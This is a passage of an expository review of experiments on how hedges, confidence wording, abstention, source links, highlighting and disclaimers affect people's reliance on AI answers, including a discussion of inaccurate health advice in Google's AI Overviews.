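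Steyvers and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence with 301 participants in the United States. For multiple-choice questions, they used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each of the four answer letters. For trivia, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

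The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but participants who read the usual explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The explanations therefore didn't convey most of the models' useful information about which answers to doubt.

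On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' internal confidence was low. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

The researchers also compared long explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length therefore works like an authority cue, because it makes an answer look better supported whether or not it is.

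The same experiment varied whether explanations began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the wording was more confident. The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to agree. In this subset, participants were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used such a system, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to depend on its wording over time.

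However, matching the wording didn't improve the participants' own answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Participants could learn from a hedge that an answer was doubtful, but they had only their own knowledge to replace it with.

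### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges are more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer unaided, and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot in Bing responses and presented as the output of a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

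One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
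| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The 58.4% in the first column is how often people working alone gave the same answer as the AI. Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often and answered significantly more questions correctly than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges changed both results in the same direction, but those differences could be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. The experiment therefore supports using first-person hedges, but doesn't establish that impersonal ones are ineffective.

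Hedges reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw unhedged answers were correct 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for participants without AI. First-person hedges narrowed this gap, but participants without AI still had the highest overall accuracy. The AI was wrong half the time, so this comparison is weak evidence about working with a more accurate system.

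Kim and colleagues explain the weaker effect of the impersonal hedge by pointing to earlier research in which first-person messages engaged people more. Their participants' comments suggest another reason. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges cited the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often cited a hard question or conflicting information.

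Hedging significantly reduced agreement only in the impersonal group, where participants agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while "It's not clear" made them doubt only the answer that contained it. Participants in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it.

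### Hedges that don't track error

Accuracy rose in this experiment even though the hedges were random, and so no more likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones. They seem to have reminded participants to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, and a search could reveal which answers were wrong.

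Such reminders can lower users' accuracy when the system is usually right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If people always reacted this way, hedging answers at random would help only when the system was right less than about 74% of the time. At 90%, the accuracy reported for GOV.UK Chat, every 100 random hedges would lead to about two fewer correct decisions. This rough calculation ignores any effect on unhedged answers.

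Misplaced certainty can also make later answers less useful. Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round trivia game in which participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one version, the AI gave five wrong answers in emphatic wording during the first 20 rounds. Participants' scores stayed lower in the remaining rounds, even though emphatic wording now reliably marked right answers. Each version had only 25 participants, but a few confident errors seem to have been enough to make people worse at using an otherwise dependable signal.

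The objection is therefore strongest against hedges that designers spread evenly across answers or that a model produces without regard to its internal confidence. The 2023 models' wording was slightly informative, since 53% of their emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of their hedged ones. The two Llama models that Rathi and colleagues tested were about equally accurate whichever kind of phrase they used. Internal confidence looks like a better basis for wording, but a developer would still have to check that it predicts errors on the questions users actually ask.

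### The same phrase, different readers

Even a well-placed hedge may mean different things to different people. One reader may take "It is most likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. Rathi and colleagues asked three people per language to rate how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The raters' agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary readers might agree less, because the researchers had selected raters whose judgements matched their own on a trial set.

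The raters disagreed mostly about where moderate certainty ends and strong certainty begins, and tended to agree about clear expressions of doubt. That suggests using a few widely separated phrases instead of a fine scale. The three levels that Steyvers and colleagues tested produced clearly different confidence on average, although some readers may have interpreted the phrases differently.

A hedge can also lose much of its force when translated. In a further experiment, Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 bilingual participants, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw 30 trivia questions in each of their two languages, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on that reply. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. But participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese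 than in English, which fits with how routinely Japanese speakers hedge.

To combine people's reliance with the models' errors, the researchers multiplied the share of emphatic replies that people relied on by the share of emphatic answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). The product is only an estimate, because the two shares come from different sets of questions and participants never saw a complete answer.

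The title's claim that people "overrely" also needs careful reading, because relying on 66% of emphatic replies isn't excessive in itself if 89% of them are right.

### Numbers instead of words

A percentage avoids the ambiguity of "most likely", but Kim and colleagues point out that even experts often misread numerical and visual expressions of uncertainty, and that people tend to find words more intuitive. However, they also cite an earlier experiment by Bansal and others in which people were better at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw an AI's numerical confidence.

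A figure such as "87% confident" can also suggest precision that nobody has achieved, because it implies that someone can distinguish 87% from 80%. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right less often than their internal confidence implied. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because the probability that a model will write a particular sentence isn't the probability that the sentence is true. A model could split its probability between two wordings of the same true statement, giving each a low probability.

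A single confidence figure for a whole answer is also hard to act on. If an answer about a benefit contains four claims, a reader who sees "87%" can't tell whether the doubtful one is the income limit or the postal address. Highlighting individual words is meant to solve this problem.

Coarser figures would avoid some of this false precision. An interface could pair a phrase with a rounded frequency, such as "Fairly sure: answers like this are right about 7 times in 10". Readers would not have to guess what "fairly sure" means. The developer could honestly make this claim only after measuring accuracy on similar questions, and would need to update it whenever the model changed.

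### Declining to answer

Refusing to answer is the strongest hedge. A system can refuse requests for advice, as GOV.UK Chat did with the inheritance tax question. It can also refuse when its answer is likely to be wrong, which prevents people from relying on the error. But refusing may also change how people treat the answers the system does give.

Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 participants each make eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received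 advice.

The effect of abstention depended on how highly people rated their own financial skills. Among the top 30% by self-rating, acceptance of advice was 53.3% with the abstaining system and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. Participants' actual accuracy before seeing advice didn't change the effect.

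Abstentions by the AI seem to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less likely to accept its advice when their first choice was wrong. In these cases, the experts initially accepted advice at similar rates under both systems. Later, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% in the group that always received advice, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, in the group that had experienced abstention. The researchers attribute this to the effort of weighing constant advice against one's own judgement, and the experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

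The choice of comparison may explain some of the decline. One group saw no advice, while the other saw a recommendation to pick a particular good option, even if the participant had already chosen an equally good one. Experts in the second group may have tired of unnecessary suggestions. The researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements drove the decline, but the experiment still compared no advice with advice that was sometimes of little use.

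The abstentions were also random, and the advice was always sound. This let the researchers isolate how people reacted to abstentions, but accepting more advice could never lead anyone to a worse option. A real system that abstained when its confidence was low would still give some wrong answers. If the abstentions made confident users more willing to accept the rest of its advice, they would accept more of those errors too.

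## Citations, explanations and highlighting in AI search

Many search engines now place an LLM-written answer above the usual list of links. The answer often comes with numbered sources and a few sentences of supporting detail, and some systems colour the parts most likely to be wrong. Sources and colouring can help readers check an answer, whereas a hedge only gives them a reason to doubt it.

On an ordinary results page, people do some checking just by looking for the answer. They see several publishers side by side, may notice that the pages disagree, and have to choose which one to believe. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that AI search offers fewer of these cues and shows its links less prominently.

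A source link makes a wrong answer, such as the 28-day appeal deadline, easier to check, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary to readers who don't open the link. Its overall effect therefore depends on how many people open it and what they find.

Explanations are less useful for checking an answer. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. An explanation reveals an error to readers only if it contains something they can recognise as wrong, such as a contradiction.

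### What people did with sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants submitted that answer in nine of them. Participants then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or challenging its answer. They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 attempts, but their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in only eight.

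Sources helped some participants. One accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. But in four of the 30 attempts in which participants checked sources, they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

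The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional LLM called Theta also answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could open Theta's sources, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with Theta.

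| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. In a statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by 6. The increase wasn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which a generic warning can't do.

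The first column looks odd because participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation, but they also rejected more right answers than when they saw both. If people reacted the same way whatever the system's accuracy, showing both would produce more correct decisions than sources alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90% accuracy, people would make about 74 correct decisions in 100 with both and 69 with sources alone. Adding sources to an explanation had no such trade-off, since people judged both right and wrong answers more accurately on average.

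### How many people opened a source

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Overall, participants opened at least one in only about 26% of the cases where they could. GOV.UK Chat's "check this answer" links also rely on users choosing to click. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, the click rate was 64%.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the sources unopened. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. Those who left the sources unopened did no worse than participants who were given none, who answered correctly 19.5% of the time. On these questions, there is therefore no sign that an unopened link made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

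Participants who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, but the researchers had picked three at random from a longer list, so some may not have contained the fact needed to answer the question. Participants may also have skimmed the page or trusted the explanation over what they read. Counting clicks as checks would include all of these cases.

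Theta's explanations were short paragraphs, and three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of these inconsistent answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, and only three questions were involved, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

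### Trusting an answer and acting on it

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about sources. They showed 4,927 people in the United States answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from what Google now calls AI Overviews. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

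People who saw reference links rated the answers 0.091 points higher than people who saw the same answers without them. They were also slightly more willing to share the answers with a friend. For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral made a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.021 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid.

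This result need not contradict the finding that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, because the two experiments varied different things. Li and Aral replaced one link and left the answer's wording unchanged. A participant who called the answer accurate despite a broken link had missed a fault in the sourcing, but hadn't necessarily accepted a false claim. Kim and colleagues changed the answer from right to wrong and attached mostly sound sources, which participants could use to discover the error.

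The outcomes also differ. Theta's users had to commit to an answer, which gave them some reason to open a link, whereas Li and Aral's participants only had to rate what they saw. Many of Li and Aral's queries were also policy debates that opening one link couldn't settle.

In the experiment with Theta, adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised participants' average rating of how well Theta justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. They also reduced agreement with the answer from 78.2% to 68.2%. People can be more impressed by a sourced answer and still be less likely to follow it when it's wrong, provided that enough of them read the sources. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have concluded that the sources did harm.

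One of Li and Aral's queries comes closer to a real conflict. Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article whose title, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", was a clue to the error. Li and Aral left this query out of their comparison of good and bad links because its original reference was already faulty. They kept it in the comparison between answers with and without references, where it was one of only three queries on which references significantly increased trust. This is one query, and the outcome was still a rating, but it suggests that a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing when people don't read the citation.

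Participants paid some attention to the links. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer that had them and averaged a third of a click more per page, though that count included all clicks, even those on the rating buttons. Most of the extra time was spent on the first three answers. Li and Aral found no evidence that anyone noticed the bad links, even when one appeared in the first answer, where people spent the most time.

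Neither experiment tested what people decide when both the answer and its sources are bad. Kim and colleagues suspect that broken or worthless sources could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy. They cite an evaluation by Liu and others that found AI search engines often made statements their sources didn't support. A genuine page can also support a wrong answer, as the CDC page did for America.gov's answer about the hepatitis B vaccine.

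### Choosing a car

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which people could search again if an answer looked wrong. The figures below come from their preprint, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, which first reported the experiments. Ninety participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and chose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a correct answer. Some participants used a conventional search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

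The first four choices were routine. For the fifth, the researchers picked the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the LLM often got wrong. The LLM tended to give the space with the rear seats up, but the task asked for it with the seats folded down.

| | Search engine | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
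| Correct on routine choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the misleading choice | 93% | 47% |

The LLM tool halved the time without reducing accuracy on routine choices. On the misleading one, whether the tool's users chose correctly depended on whether it gave them the right answer. Thirty of the 51 asked only one question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and accepted it. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for a large car. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable, so the LLM's users seem not to have noticed the error.

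The search engine's users took longer partly because they had to find the measurements in the search results or on the linked pages, whereas the LLM's users could finish without seeing a source. Ordinary search works a little like a structural control because it makes reading a source part of the task. Much of the time that AI search saves comes from removing that step. The comparison doesn't test citations, though, because the LLM tool had no source links.

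In a second experiment, the researchers used colour to encourage more checking. Each of 120 participants used an LLM tool to make three choices, the last one misleading. One group saw plain text, another saw measurements in red when the LLM's confidence was low, and a third saw red for low confidence and green for high. On the misleading choice, 26% of the plain-text group were correct, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

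The colours seem to have worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among plain-text participants who began by asking for the whole comparison, two of 19 asked a useful follow-up question on the misleading choice, the same number as on the routine choice before it. In the two groups with highlighting, the number rose from five of 24 on the routine choice to 15 of 31 on the misleading one.

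But the experiment's conditions favoured highlighting. The LLM had been given correct measurements for every question except the first one about the misleading pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure, whereas a real system might repeat its mistake. Even with this help, more than four in ten participants in the highlighted groups made the wrong choice.

Li and Aral also found that highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points. They report a drop both with orange highlighting alone, which marked low confidence, and with orange and green together. But their figures suggest that nearly all of the drop came from the orange-only version, where trust was 0.338 points lower than in the two-colour version. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, trust in the two-colour answers was almost the same as in answers with no highlighting.

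Li and Aral's participants also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, whereas Spatharioti's participants investigated further. This may be because Spatharioti's car buyers could ask again when they saw a red number, while Li and Aral's participants had no search box and only had to give a rating. Li and Aral's highlighted answers also had no source links.

### What the colours measure

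An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its internal confidence is the probability it assigned to each one. Spatharioti and colleagues used these probabilities to colour the measurements. For a number above 1, they used the probability of the whole-number part, so the colour of "47.2" depended on the probability of "47". For a number below 1, such as 0.248, they used the probability of the digits after the decimal point. Measurements were red if the probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. They ran the second experiment on GPT-3 instead of GPT-3.5 because GPT-3.5 didn't provide these probabilities.

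A low probability may mean only that the LLM had several ways to write the same fact. Suppose an LLM has written "You must appeal within" and chooses the next token from these invented probabilities:

| Possible next token | Unsure how to phrase it | Unsure of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "21" (days) | 45% | 45% |
| "three" (weeks) | 30% | 5% |
| "twenty" (-one days) | 20% | 5% |
| "28" (days) | 2% | 40% |
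| Anything else | 3% | 5% |

If the software picks the most likely token, the LLM writes "21" in both cases and the interface colours it red. In the first case, 95% of the probability leads to the correct deadline but is split between different ways of writing it. In the second, the LLM came close to giving the wrong deadline. A reader can't tell from the colour which case it is.

Highlighting unlikely words works better for measurements than for ordinary prose, because there are few ways to write a number once the unit is fixed. In a sentence about the causes of inflation, almost every word has a reasonable alternative. The interface would therefore highlight many harmless choices, and readers would learn to ignore the highlighting.

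The opposite error, colouring false text green, is more dangerous. If an outdated deadline appears on hundreds of web pages, an LLM may assign it a high probability, and the interface will colour it green. An early mistake can also make later text look certain. If the LLM writes the wrong cargo space and then correctly divides it by the car's length, it may assign the resulting ratio a high probability. The interface would then colour the wrong ratio green.

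Some designers have therefore tried other signals. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and others in which highlighting the parts of LLM-written code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting improbable tokens. Google's chatbot, first called Bard and now Gemini, coloured statements according to whether a web search found supporting or conflicting content. Li and Aral copied this scheme by hand. The scheme avoids the problem of phrasing, but a false claim that many websites repeat could still appear in green.

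In a June 2026 review of the evidence, Blanchard and colleagues doubted that organisations would add word-by-word highlighting to their own AI advisors and considered source links more practical. The experiments described here date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now well out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. People's reactions to a wrong answer may have changed less, although users get less practice at catching errors when a system makes fewer of them.

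### Google's health answers

Google's AI Overviews bring these features to a very large audience. In late 2024, Li and Aral sent 11,372 real search queries to Google in each of seven countries, and AI answers appeared for 51% of the health queries. Gregory (2026) writes in *Don't swallow it whole Google's threat to health*, published in The Guardian Weekly, that a medical question on Google produced a list of links for more than two decades but now probably produces an AI response. Experts warned him about the "confident authority" of these responses.

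An investigation published by The Guardian (2026) on 2 January found that some of Google's AI summaries gave inaccurate health information and put people at risk. In one example, the AI advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods (Health Tech World, *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). Specialists said that this is the opposite of standard advice, and that following the AI's advice could make patients more likely to die.

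Google disputed the findings, according to Search Engine Journal. It said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, from what it could assess, the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual, and that the feature was about as accurate as its other search features, such as featured snippets (highlighted extracts from web pages at the top of some results). Google said it takes action under its policies when an AI Overview misinterprets a page or misses context.

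The links are a weak defence because a reputable source protects patients only if the summary matches it or if they open it and notice the difference. The comparison with featured snippets is incomplete because a snippet shows the words of one named page, while an AI Overview combines several pages into new sentences. An average across all searches also doesn't show how often answers about cancer are wrong or how serious those errors are.

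Google has said that AI Overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". In February 2026, the Guardian reported that no such disclaimer appeared when people first saw medical advice. According to the story, which the Irish Examiner republished as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, readers saw a warning only if they clicked "Show more", and then only below all the additional advice, in smaller and lighter type.

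Google's statement and the Guardian's finding can both be true because the warning existed but came after most of the answer. Wogalter and colleagues say a warning should stand out and appear close to the hazard, and this one did neither. Someone who left after the opening lines would have seen the advice without the warning. Clicking would have shown them more supporting detail before they reached the warning, and in the experiment with Theta, supporting detail made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

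More people would see the disclaimer if it were moved to the top. But a recommendation to consult a doctor is equally sensible beside good and bad medical advice, so a patient with pancreatic cancer wouldn't have known from it to question the advice about fat.

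## The standing notice that AI can make mistakes

ChatGPT keeps a notice in view that reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." By contrast, a reader could finish Google's health advice without reaching its disclaimer. An organisation can add a notice like ChatGPT's to any system without knowing where the system fails. Researchers have tested several versions in randomised experiments, with mixed results. Warnings seem to help most when people can check the answer themselves.

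### Medical students and a second opinion

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. Every case included signs of both diagnoses, so neither was clearly right. Feedback attributed to ChatGPT then argued that the diagnosis the student had not chosen was correct, and the student could switch. One randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently with this feedback, and the other group didn't.

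Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval covers rates with the notice from about 8% to about 32%, so the notice could have halved or doubled switching without the trial detecting it. Judging by the interval's width, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, such as a fall from 15% to 5%. These conversions are rough because the researchers' statistical model also allowed for differences between students.

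The notice also could not reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT much, because they rejected its advice about 85% of the time without the notice. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.15, half the average in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already so low that further warnings have little effect.

Medical students don't always resist an AI's advice so firmly. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than those who saw no explanation, so there were more errors for a notice to prevent. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

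The title's claim that warnings "fail" is too strong. The trial makes a large effect unlikely among students who were already sceptical, but it can't show whether a notice helps people reject wrong advice, because switching to the other diagnosis wasn't a mistake. The notice may have had a subtler effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

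### Law-school questions and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people in the United States questions with right answers. Each participant got two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often and asked participants not to consult outside sources.

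One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw advice with highlights on words to which the LLM had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it or left out the final step of a calculation, so participants had to work out the advice.

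The table shows how often participants adopted the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio of right to wrong | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance, and the disclaimer's reduction was borderline significant. The ratio in the last row, the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, would be 1 if people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Only the disclaimer, the easiest of the three interventions to implement, raised it significantly.

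The evidence for this success is weak. The researchers made 12 comparisons between the ratio and the control group's, because they tested three measures and scored the jar estimates in three ways, and they didn't correct for multiple tests. If none of the measures had worked, chance would have produced an average of 0.6 significant results in 12, and they found one. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the control group and any other group on either task.

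The disclaimer was also less effective for the jar estimates. It made people move less far towards the AI's figure, but it didn't significantly improve the ratio, whichever way the researchers scored the answers. When the AI's figure was no better than a participant's own, the share who almost completely adopted it fell from 32% to 21%. When the AI's figure was better, the share fell from 47% to 39%, which could be due to chance. Bo, Wan and Anderson report that such measures generally reduce overreliance but mostly fail to improve appropriate reliance.

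The two tasks may have produced different results because people could check the advice in only one of them. Someone who doubts an argument about a logic question can reread the question and look for the flaw, but can't check an estimate of 700 jellybeans by counting the hidden ones. But people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the control group did, so there is no direct sign that they examined it more closely.

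Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. Across the four groups, people gained more confidence on the LSAT questions after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after making the right choice. The disclaimer helped a little. Among people who followed the AI, only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice, and this difference didn't appear in the jar task.

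### Doubting AI but believing the article

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) asked 603 US adults to read an article and then rate statements about economics and about their trust in AI-generated content. Most participants read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners end up benefiting everyone. A control group read about a retiring radio host.

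Some participants saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the economics article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reflect human biases and can produce falsehoods. The long passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced these readers' answers about as much as those of people who saw no warning. The short notice had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence. A further analysis found that the results for influence were 5.8 times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one.

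In a second experiment with 620 people, the article included invented experts and statistics, and the researchers expanded the warning passage to 301 words. The warning again lowered trust and may have slightly weakened the article's influence, but the effect on influence wasn't statistically significant. Another group read the article followed by a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly weakened the article's influence, although its effect didn't differ significantly from that of the warning. Participants who read both the warning and the correction gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the article.

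Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning made people doubtful but that they didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied some of the missing knowledge, but a chatbot's operator can't write a correction for errors it hasn't found. The experiment is also an imperfect test of how warnings work on factual errors, because the researchers measured agreement with a disputed economic theory, and a reader could have dismissed the invented statistics and still favoured tax cuts.

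### Experiments in which warnings helped

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with better results. Participants judged whether dark or light cells predominated in images of tissue samples from patients who might have an invented disease. A fictional AI advised them on 60 samples and consistently made one type of error, either finding the disease in healthy patients or missing it in sick ones. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

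In the first experiment, with 175 participants, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another learned that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third received no figure. The first two descriptions are equivalent, but emphasising errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and acquiring the bias. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, a general message that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias people acquired.

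The third experiment added a group who classified every sample without AI. The warning again gave some protection against the faulty AI, but people who had its help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

A general warning was unusually likely to help in these experiments. Participants could see the cells and knew the rule for classifying them. Because the AI repeated the same type of error, anyone who started looking closely had a good chance of spotting the pattern. When a chatbot gives a wrong deadline, the user sees no such evidence of the error, and the chatbot's next mistake may be about something else.

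A reminder may also have helped students in a classroom experiment in March and April 2024. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues studied 199 students on a university database course in Canada. They had the students answer a multiple-answer question alone and then revise their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." The LLM wrote the reminders, so their wording varied.

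The tutor handled the question badly. After using it, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 while becoming more confident in their answers. Students who saw the reminders lost an average of 0.05 marks and made 1.04 changes to their answers, while the others lost 0.14 marks and made 1.26 changes. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one in marks came close (p = 0.06). The study therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that the reminders reduced reliance on wrong advice.

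Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, a significant difference. They may have explained their own reasoning more fully or questioned the tutor's, although message length is a crude measure of thought.

### Specificity, timing and the chance to check

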